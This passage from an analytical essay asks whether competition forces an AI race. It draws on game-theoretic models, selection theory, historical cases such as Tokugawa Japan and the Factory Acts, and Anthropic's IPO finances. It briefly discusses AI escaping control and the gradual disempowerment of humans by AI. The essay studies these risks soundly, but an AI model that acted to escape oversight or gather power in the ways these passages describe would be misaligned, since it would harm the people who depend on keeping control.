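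*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a race already under way. Tan argues that a disaster would harm both players equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy first. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so, and Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A worse disaster enlarges the region because it lowers the expected value of deploying without giving either player a reason to wait. The Lowy Institute analysis uses the term in the same way.

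The risk of disaster cancels out of a firm's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so if the risk is the same whoever deploys. Suppose that victory is worth 10, defeat 0 and disaster −100, and that either firm's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Deploying first is then worth −12 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20, a difference of 8 points in favour of deploying. The difference is still 8 points if disaster is worth −1,000.

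But if the rival's system has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, waiting is better by 2 points in the first case and by 92 in the second. The worse the disaster, the more a small difference in risk matters. The cancellation also fails if waiting makes the rival more likely to wait too.

Tan says the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues arises because the countries in their model choose before the race begins. That is a fair description of their basic model, but it doesn't settle which model fits AI better. Developers face the decision again each time they train or release a system, and can change course after the race has begun.

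Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the danger depend on how the winner behaved. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A state that pauses to make its system safe has no chance of causing one, and might still win later. In a race where the winner takes everything, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −*C*. If the two states are equally capable and fairly sure what superintelligence requires, their formulas give these results:

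| Cost of disaster, *C* | What the states do |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if the other does |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If states are less sure what superintelligence requires, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is then less certain to win.

Unequal states can choose opposite policies. Suppose that one state would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, and that *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

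Roussel and colleagues think that people's estimates of *C* are rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' open letters and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are good evidence that people are more worried, but they don't show how bad American or Chinese leaders think a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

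Real competitors can change their minds, but a model with only one round of choices leaves this out. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Either country can punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating from then on. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat can keep both at the baseline pace, provided that they are better off in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, the threat is weaker because there are fewer rounds to carry it out.

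*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. They race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of risk, they might do either.

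Firms that care only about profit will tolerate a lot of risk. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the risk is constant while they race, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that pacing is better for both firms only when racing carries a risk of more than about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to other people.

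Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another, so they can use information only to decide how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and a rival that knows this has a reason not to speed up. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a poor reason for AI companies to keep their capabilities secret.

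Competition can even make firms release AI too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) considered two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. An early release gives a firm a larger share of the market, but it also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. If the two systems are similar and private testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk.

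In their model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, there is first a race to the bottom, then too little early release, and finally none. "Too little" means less than would maximise the firms' combined profits, which could still be too much for everyone else. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any more harm, so the model fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes control.

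### The numbers behind the result

These models show that leaders who want to avoid disaster can rationally take actions that make it more likely. The race argument needs this mechanism, but whether it leads to a race depends on the payoffs and probabilities that the modellers choose. "Incentives force it" is therefore a claim about the real-world values of those payoffs and probabilities, which have to be measured.

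*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race in which an Unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps and a Safe choice moves it one. Unsafe gives a company a higher payoff in each round whatever the other company does, and the only danger is a later setback that affects only the winner. Players who choose Unsafe are responding to payoffs that the game's designers chose, so their choices cannot show that real companies face similar payoffs.

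*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for three competing labs advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing power that each lab spends on making its AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

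Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research. At that speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, meaning the total danger over the whole period, by 0.083. Without competition for the prize, a lab would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075. Gan therefore chose a strength of competition that would make the labs refuse to slow down.

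This shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but not how strong it actually is. For some other starting figures, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition makes that research share the labs' best choice. Gan calls the baseline illustrative, so the 18 and 69 months are illustrative too. The comparison between policies is more useful than these figures. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs.

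The value of winning is also uncertain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that racing advocates often assume the winner can impose its will on everyone else. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to achieve its aims in either country. If a state that lost the race safely would keep 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries for two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall from about 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Each state would then pause if the other did, even if a disaster were only as bad as victory is good.

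Some of the most important numbers describe what leaders believe about their rivals, and these are especially hard to measure because leaders have reasons to misreport them. An executive who wants to avoid regulation can say that competitors will never slow down, and a government that wants a larger military budget can say the same about a foreign power. Each might believe it, but their public statements are weak evidence of how confident they are.

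## Competition that eliminates those who do not adapt

Outsiders may never learn what executives and governments really believe about their rivals, but they may not need to if competition works by selection. An industry can then change without anyone in it changing their mind. Firms that work one way grow while the others shrink or close, and the industry ends up looking as if all its managers had chosen the winning method.

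### Profit without a plan

The classic version of this argument comes from Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profits, but Alchian pointed out that this doesn't tell a firm what to do when results are uncertain. If one product has a higher average profit and another has a lower risk of loss, neither is clearly the profit-maximising choice. He argued that economists could still predict which firms would last, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whether their managers were clever or lucky. A firm can survive without being good if it is better than its actual competitors.

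He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be in a few hours, although none of the travellers can. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed route.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and no business owner adjusts his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. An economist who relied on a survey of the owners would miss this change, because every owner would truthfully say that he had not adjusted his workforce.

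Competition could lower an industry's safety standards in this way even if no company lowers its own. Suppose two AI developers start at the same size and never change their safety policies. The careful one grows by 50% a year and the careless one by 100%. The careful developer's share of their combined business falls from 50% to about 30% after three years and about 5% after ten.

Elimination by competition is a complete mechanism, with the feedback loop Elster demands. It also supports the second half of the premise that those who hold back give in or lose their place. But it works only if carelessness makes a company grow faster.

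### Luck, prices and investors

Alchian argued that selection can only choose among the methods firms have actually tried, so the winning method need not be the best one. He also thought that greater uncertainty gave "venturesome and lucky" people a better chance of beating careful ones. He illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about 80 pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if players left their games to their heirs, about 8 would. (Alchian's own figures were slightly higher.) A firm's long survival therefore doesn't prove that its method is good unless we know how many firms started. Similarly, if today's leading AI developers all work in a hurry, we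 can't conclude that hurrying made them leaders until we have counted the hurried companies that failed.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, reviewed later mathematical work on Alchian's idea and concluded that it holds in some markets but not others. It works well if prices are fixed and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. But prices change as firms grow, so the most profitable method can depend on what everyone else is doing, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. A careful AI developer might therefore do badly among other careful developers, because its testing would win it no extra customers. It might do well among careless ones, because it would be the only supplier that hospitals trusted. Selection would then preserve a mixture of careful and careless developers.

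Most young companies also depend on investors. Blume and Easley explain that investors with mistaken expectations can fund firms that do not maximise profits, and that the survival of those firms then depends on how their investors fare. The mistaken investors don't always lose their money. In markets where people cannot trade every kind of risk, optimists can push the price of an asset so high that better-informed people choose to spend more and save less, and gradually drop out of the market. An AI company can therefore survive for years because of what its backers believe, and those beliefs could protect a careful company as easily as a reckless one.

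### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe extended selection from firms to whole societies. Critics of technological determinism had long objected that people make all the decisions, so it is hard to see how technology could drive history. Dafoe offered a theory called military–economic adaptationism as the "missing mechanism". It applies under three conditions:

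- Competition between groups is intense and lasts a long time.
- Technology makes new social and economic arrangements possible.
- Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them an advantage.

When a technology brings wealth or military power to the groups that adopt it, other groups have to adopt it too or lose resources to them. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled a well-known argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door. He replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

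An arrangement can spread through competition even though it makes most people's lives worse. Dafoe's example is farming. He said the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Farming could still have spread if farmers fed larger populations and used their numbers to take land from hunter-gatherers.

Another implication is that reformers can waste their efforts. Dafoe thinks a competitive system sometimes resists change as strongly as people pursue it, so anyone who wants to change history should first find out where the resistance is weak. He also thinks a society can defeat its neighbours and then fail because it has ruined the environment it depends on.

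Dafoe defended the search for large patterns by comparing it to the study of tides. Someone who noticed that the sea rises and falls with the Moon would have been right, even before anyone could explain how the Moon moves water. Cohen had defended functional explanation in a similar way, but Dafoe also proposed a mechanism.

### Adapting before the blow falls

Wars and bankruptcies are rare in most people's daily lives, and historians who study decisions closely seldom see either force a decision. Dafoe answers that competition can still shape decisions through *vicarious selection*, in which people imagine what competition would do to them and adapt before it happens. Aircraft designers, for example, test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones, rather than building aeroplanes to see which crash. A government can similarly reform its army after watching a neighbour lose a war.

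This makes the theory more plausible, because it explains how competition can shape a society that no one has invaded. It also makes the theory harder to check because, as Dafoe acknowledged, one could "equally say" that the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness drives behaviour, rather than competition itself.

The wind tunnel comparison also has a weakness. Engineers trust wind tunnels because they can compare the results with real flights, while executives and generals have far fewer chances to check their expectations. If they overestimate a threat, they will adapt to a pressure that does not exist, and they may never discover the mistake if their rivals have made it too.

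### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. As he tells it, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the Japanese forgot how to make them. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years, a revolution replaced the shogunate with a government determined to modernise.

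The story that Japan abandoned firearms became popular through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject it. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class had 200. Villagers mostly used them to hunt animals such as boar and deer. After a large armed uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but he lost his post and his successor returned the guns.

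The shogunate restricted gunmaking. The newsletter writer lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, says that from 1607 gunmakers needed the central government's approval for every order, and that for most of the eighteenth century the government ordered only 35 large matchlocks one year and 250 small ones the next. But some lords evaded the rules. According to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and set up a works that produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

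Historians disagree about why gunmaking declined. The newsletter quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended production and so kept guns from regional lords. Both explanations are compatible with Dafoe's theory. On Lorge's account, military competition was too weak to make anyone improve their guns, and on Astroth's, the shogunate suppressed the competition itself.

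Still, the historians' objections make the case less useful as a test. Dafoe chose Japan because its people seemed to have resisted military and economic pressure to compete. If they kept their guns and faced little competition, Japan is a weak example of such resistance. Even so, Japanese weapons fell far behind Western ones, and this mattered a great deal once Western ships arrived.

The years just before Perry's arrival are better evidence for vicarious selection. The domain of Saga was responsible for guarding Nagasaki harbour, which a British warship had entered in 1808 disguised as a Dutch trader. The Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain’s Modernization* explains that this incident and China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1840 to 1842 led Saga to build a furnace for casting metal cannons in 1850, three years before Perry arrived.

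The shogunate reacted very differently during the same period. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki gunsmith, had studied Dutch firearms and founded a school of Western gunnery in 1834. According to MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon*, the authorities arrested him in 1842 for advocating Western technology and held him until 1853. Both governments could learn from China's defeat, but one built a furnace and the other kept its leading expert in prison. How people respond to a foreseeable threat therefore depends on who is in charge and what they think the threat means, not just on the threat itself.

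After Perry's arrival, the shogunate changed course. It opened a naval training centre and had Saga make cannons, 50 of them according to the Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain*. The shogunate fell anyway, but Japan remained independent. Competition removed a government that had adapted late, and the society then adapted under new leaders.

### The British electricity grid

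Dafoe takes his other case, Britain's electricity supply, from Thomas Hughes. Britain had many small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says this arrangement lasted until its costs became excessive, and that the crisis of war often brings about such a change.

In the interview he dated the change to the Second World War, but Hughes shows in *Managing Change* that Parliament decided to build the national Grid in 1926. The engineer Charles Merz had advocated larger systems since at least 1905, when he supported a bill to unify London's supply. It failed because local interests were too strong in Parliament. In a 1917 government report he appealed to national survival, arguing that the leading industrial powers used the most advanced energy technology, so Britain had to adopt regional supply to lead. Parliament passed a law in 1919 but left out the powers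 that an integrated system needed. A committee strongly influenced by Merz's ideas then reported that people in Britain used less electricity than people in the United States, Switzerland, Tasmania and Shanghai, and Parliament passed the 1926 act.

Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that the state cared more about security than efficiency. A network with many routes could keep factories running through an air raid, a strike, sabotage or an accident. But the policy also led to wider use of electricity, which made Britain more dependent on coal and so more vulnerable to any interruption in coal supplies to its power stations.

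Rivalry with other countries clearly helped Merz to win the argument. But no rival had conquered Britain or driven it out of world trade, and Merz had wanted larger systems long before he appealed to national survival. Hughes also mentions unemployment and calls from some Labour members for public ownership. The case shows that people can use the threat of competition to persuade a government, but it doesn't show how much Britain would have lost by keeping its local power stations, or that competition would have forced the change without someone like Merz pressing for it.

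### The limits of the theory

Dafoe thought that selection constrains people most where nature sets the rules, and least in a well-regulated economy. A badly designed aeroplane will not fly, whatever the law says. Companies compete under rules that people wrote, so what counts as an advantage depends partly on those rules. For example, a law can make a dangerous product unprofitable.

He also warned that loose use of the theory invites just-so stories, which explain a practice by an advantage that someone thought of afterwards. Both historical cases illustrate this risk. If the Japanese had kept improving their guns, a supporter of the theory could have credited competition between lords. Since they didn't, the supporter can say that the sea protected them. Hughes emphasises the Grid's economic benefits and Coleman its security benefits, and a theory of "military–economic" competition is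 compatible with either account. As with Barnett and colleagues' theory, supporters can guard against this by committing to predictions in advance.

### Too few companies and too little time

Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race. In the interview he applied determinism to the timing of AI discoveries. The main ideas behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any PhD student to experiment, someone is likely to find the remaining breakthroughs. This argument, like Heilbroner's fixed order of inventions, supports only the premise that the capability will become available to someone.

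He thinks competition leaves room for choice. He described AI safety research as an attempt to put more effort into safety than the market would, much as someone might have invented the seatbelt before the car. He warned that this is difficult because people have to find a workable path that others are neglecting and predict where it will lead. He also said that a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people at turning points in history. He joined DeepMind partly to advise its leaders, which would make little sense if selection fixed the outcome whoever was in charge.

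Dafoe's conditions only partly fit frontier AI companies. AI clearly makes new arrangements possible, and the competition is intense. But the competition has not lasted long, and governments can regulate the economy it takes place in. The race argument also has to show, rather than assume, that skipping safety work gives a company an advantage.

Selection also needs enough companies for differences in survival to outweigh luck. Suppose three careful and two careless developers are at the frontier. Each careful one has a 10% chance of dropping out each year, and each careless one has a 5% chance. After three years, there is still a 39% chance that all three careful developers remain. In an industry with thousands of firms, 27% of the careful ones and 14% of the careless ones would have dropped out, and the pattern would be obvious. Five companies that hire one another's staff and copy one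 another's methods may provide even fewer than five independent trials.

Companies with plenty of money also take longer to fail. Google can support DeepMind with its other businesses, and other developers can lose money as long as investors believe in them. It is hard to name a leading developer that closed because it was too careful. Companies can fall behind without closing, as in the example of the two developers with different growth rates, and this could matter within three years. But anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that safety work caused the slower growth, rather than a worse product or a shortage of chips.

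Competition is also unlikely to weed out reckless companies soon enough, even if recklessness would ruin them in the long run. A company that runs a 2% risk of disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, and in that time it may grow faster than its careful rivals. If a disaster does happen and harms everyone, it will not leave the careful companies in charge of the industry.

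Imitation can work much faster than elimination because it needs only one visible success and no firm has to fail. Alchian thought managers who face uncertainty copy whatever successful firms have in common, partly to avoid making a decision they might have to answer for. But managers can copy the wrong thing. If a company releases a popular product after little testing, its rivals may copy the lack of testing even though the product's quality attracted the customers.

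### Fear of losing

States face fewer outside constraints than companies do, because no world government sets the rules of their competition. If two great powers went to war, selection between them could be severe. But conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and only a few states could build frontier AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really adopts new technology to avoid being invaded. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but added that a warning about losing a strategic position to an adversary can still be "very motivating" in domestic politics. A warning can have this effect even if it is mistaken.

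Fear of losing has probably shaped the AI race more than elimination has so far. OpenAI changed its legal form before richer rivals had driven it out, and the players who turned to Unsafe development in the race experiment had not seen anyone removed from the game for being careful.

If this is right, the race argument still depends on what leaders believe, even though selection seemed to remove that dependence. Leaders may race even though they would prefer not to, but whether they do depends on what they expect to happen if they wait. They have little to base those expectations on. Saga could learn from China's defeat, but no country has yet lost a war because a rival built superintelligence first, and if one does, it may then be too late to learn from it.

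Mistaken expectations can also sustain themselves. In a stag hunt, two hunters who each expect the other to chase rabbits will both chase rabbits. Companies could likewise keep racing even if a careful company would have kept its customers, and they would not find out unless one of them waited. Anthropic's delayed training run may give its rivals some evidence about this.

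## The rules of competition and the state that sets them

The consequences of waiting depend partly on a company's debts, how easily its customers can leave and what the law makes it pay for. The historian Robert Brenner thought that such arrangements explain why competition pushes technology forward at all. In an essay in Roemer's collection, he argued that for most of history producers could safely ignore a rival's better methods, and that they came under pressure only when they had to sell to survive.

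### How producers came to depend on the market

Adam Smith thought that people specialise and trade because they gain by it. A weaver who makes only cloth has to buy bread and thread, so she has to sell her cloth at about the price other weavers charge. To match them, she has to keep cutting her costs. Brenner agreed that this pressure drives modern economic growth, but he objected that Smith took it for granted that people would specialise, when most people in the past had good reasons not to.

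Medieval peasants usually held enough land and tools to feed themselves. Harvests were unreliable, and a family that grew only flax could starve when grain was expensive, so peasants grew most of what they needed and sold what was left. They also tended to divide their land among several children, which made farms smaller and harder to improve.

Lords lived on a share of the harvest that they took by force. A lord could order his serfs to use better equipment, but serfs with plots of their own had no reason to use it carefully, and he could not dismiss them. Most lords therefore got a better return from soldiers, who could extract more from the peasants or seize land from another lord. Brenner called this *political accumulation*. On his account, rivalry among lords mostly drew resources away from better farming, whereas Levine and Wright thought that rivalry encouraged it.

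| | Source of income | What happens if a neighbour farms more cheaply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peasant with a secure plot | Grows the family's own food | Nothing: the peasant keeps the plot |
| Lord | Takes part of the harvest by force | Nothing, unless the neighbour spends the gain on soldiers |
| Tenant farmer on a commercial lease | Sells crops to pay the rent | The neighbour can outbid the tenant for the lease |

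Only the tenant is in a state of *market dependence*, the condition of producers who must sell competitively in order to survive.

Brenner's argument is an objection to Cohen's theory, in which productive power grows and property relations adapt to it. Brenner accepted that people in feudal societies invented useful things. But no one had to adopt them, and a lord who wanted more income had an easier way to get it. Even a technique that everyone adopted would raise output only once, whereas producers who depend on the market have to look for the next improvement as soon as they have copied the last. Brenner thought that people who expect new techniques to spread by themselves are assuming the competition between producers that they set out to explain.

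Trade could not start the process either. A lord who wanted imported weapons would demand more from his peasants to pay for them. If he freed the peasants, they would stop paying him, and if he also evicted them, they would have no reason to stay and work for him. Brenner concluded that capitalism was an unintended result of conflicts between lords and peasants. In a 1976 article, he had argued that English peasants won their personal freedom but not secure rights to their land, so lords could lease it to the highest bidder. French peasants kept their land, and farming in France improved much more slowly. Historians still argue about this comparison.

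Brenner left open the possibility that small improvements could add up to real development without capitalism, which is close to what Wright believed. Brenner's argument is strongest against the idea that better technology will lead to the right property relations.

If Brenner is right, competitive pressure is partly a product of politics, but that doesn't make it easy to remove. An English tenant who fell behind in 1700 could lose his farm, and he could not change property law by himself.

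### What an AI developer has to pay for

A university laboratory that publishes a year late may lose prestige, but it can usually continue its work. OpenAI was in a similar position until it needed more money than its donors would give.

Anthropic's dependence is easier to measure, because it published its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion is due within 12 months.

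These commitments put Anthropic in roughly the position of a tenant farmer who owes rent, because it can meet the later ones only if customers keep buying more or investors keep providing money. Customers can also switch to other providers, and Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

Unlike most tenant farmers, Anthropic has large financial reserves. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice its spending commitments for the following year. So it could survive a delay of several months, but a long pause that its rivals did not join would be much harder to fund. Anthropic also chose this form of dependence. It had been paying much more for computing power under short-term contracts, and it expects its own infrastructure to be cheaper.

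The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its research unless the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself. A month later, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks. The delay suggests that Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about small slowdowns, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a large loss.

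ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that going public would bring new pressure for profits. The company's rules give its leaders some protection from this pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote the leadership out for being careful. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and reduce the wealth of employees who own stock.

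Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast. But if the company does expect this, it has a reason to want rules that slow its competitors too.

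### The potters who asked for a law

Some British employers wanted rules of this kind in the nineteenth century. In his chapter on the working day, Marx quoted an official inquiry into child labour in the Staffordshire potteries. One nine-year-old, William Wood, had started work before he was eight, carrying moulds from six in the morning until about nine at night. In 1863, Josiah Wedgwood and Sons and 25 other pottery firms petitioned for legislation. They said they deplored such conditions but that competition made it impossible to prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". In terms of the payoff models, the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma and wanted Parliament to change the payoffs.

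Marx also described a voluntary agreement among cotton manufacturers in Blackburn to shorten working hours for a fixed period while cotton was expensive. The period ended in 1871. The richer manufacturers took advantage of the reduced supply to expand their own business. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

Both cases support the race argument's claim that those who hold back lose out. But they also show how people can change the rules. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864, a year after the petition.

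Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down resembles the potters' petition. Karpf is suspicious of it because Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His suspicion is reasonable, since a leader may benefit from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But in Blackburn the weaker firms wanted a law, so which companies benefit depends on the rule. And the potters would still have been right about the children even if they had stood to profit from their law.

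The potters got their law quickly because other people had spent decades building the system of factory law it belonged to. According to Marx, Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but provided no money to enforce them. The 1833 Act introduced inspectors and limited the hours of children and teenagers in textile mills. A law of 1847 gave women and teenagers a ten-hour day from 1848. Mill owners responded by cutting wages and running complicated shifts that made it hard for inspectors to tell how long anyone had worked. In 1850 a court ruled in the owners' favour, and Parliament settled the dispute with fixed hours and a slightly longer working day.

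Marx gave more than one explanation for these laws. One was that employers were wearing out the workforce and the country had to preserve it with laws, which he compared to the imported fertiliser that farmers spread on exhausted fields. This is a functional explanation, and Elster's objection applies to it. Each mill owner gained from long hours while the damage to the workforce fell on everyone, so the need for a law does not explain how anyone got it passed.

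In his other explanation, the mechanism is political struggle. In the 1840s, workers campaigned for the ten-hour day while the Chartist movement demanded the vote. They found allies among landowning Tories, who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for helping to repeal the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Once the ten-hour law was in force, factory inspectors reported evasions, and owners who obeyed it complained about competitors who did not. Marx called this process a "protracted civil war" between capitalists and workers.

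This account is much more convincing because it shows who acted and why. It also makes the result look less certain. If landowners and manufacturers had not quarrelled over grain, workers might have waited much longer. The most relevant lesson for AI may be about timing. Parliament could act within a year in 1864 because it had working laws and inspectors to extend, whereas governments are still building the equivalent for AI.

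Opponents of the Acts had predicted ruin. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that mills earned their entire profit in the last hour of the day, so shortening the day by an hour would eliminate it. Marx ridiculed the calculation and wrote that the regulated industries developed wonderfully between 1853 and 1860. Companies that oppose a safety rule today may be better at estimating its cost, but they have the same reason to exaggerate it.

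### When a government depends on investors

A determinist can reply that governments are under pressure too. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that markets punish reform automatically. Suppose a government proposes stricter pollution rules. Factory owners expect lower profits and cancel plans to expand, people lose jobs, and voters blame the government. The owners need not conspire or even intend to influence policy. Officials who foresee this may never propose the rules.

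The sociologist Fred Block had made a similar argument in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977). Officials need tax revenue and public support, both of which depend on a healthy economy, so they try to maintain business confidence. Block also explained why reforms happen anyway. Officials can respond more freely to pressure from workers during a war, when the government directs much of the economy, or during a depression, when business confidence is already low.

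Block's account fits the ten-hour law fairly well. As Marx mentions, many mills were already closed or working short hours because of the crisis of 1846 and 1847, so employers had less to lose at first. Many members of Parliament also lived on income from land, which made them less dependent on the mills.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this kind of theory with a mathematical model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). They found that the right kind of tax, once it is in place, lets a government redistribute almost any amount without reducing investment. A simplified example shows why. An owner has £100 of profit, which she can withdraw and spend now or reinvest for a year at 10%. The government takes 40% of whatever she withdraws and nothing from what she reinvests.

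| | Withdraw now | Reinvest, then withdraw next year | Gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| Tax in both years | £60 | £66 | 10% |
| Tax begins next year | £100 | £66 | −34% |

A permanent tax makes the owner poorer, but she still gains 10% by reinvesting. If she expects a future tax, however, she should take her money out at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore thought that dependence on investors constrains a government mainly while investors expect a reform. The example assumes that the owner can't avoid the tax by moving her money abroad.

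Unlike this tax, a safety rule makes AI itself more expensive to develop, so it could permanently reduce investment in AI. But governments depend on investment in general, and money that leaves AI can go into something else. The point about anticipation applies more directly to safety rules. If a rule will cover only models trained after a certain date, developers have a reason to rush to train models before then. Legislators can weaken that reason by covering existing models too.

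### If governments stop needing workers

Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army and civil service, which gives citizens some power over them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI takes over these roles, governments will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Economic and political changes could also reinforce each other, because the owners of automated companies could use their wealth to obtain laws that favour automation. People who tried to resist these changes would be at a disadvantage against rivals who did not.

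Lindblom and Block thought that governments favour investors because they need investment. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to workers. If both arguments are right, automation will weaken workers' influence over the state while making investors more important.

The Factory Acts partly support this. Most British workers could not vote in 1847, so they had to rely on other kinds of power, such as their ability to strike or cause disorder. Marx also took falling physical standards for army recruits in France and Germany as a sign that overwork was damaging the population's health. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers would have had fewer reasons to limit overwork.

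Pensioners are a good counterexample. Democratic governments do not need their labour but still spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Political rights can therefore protect people whose work no one needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have always lived alongside workers whom the government did need, and that no one knows how secure the right to vote would be without those workers. That long-run worry is reasonable, and it gives people a reason to write good rules in the next few years, while governments still need their labour.

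### Lobbying, an accord and a lawsuit

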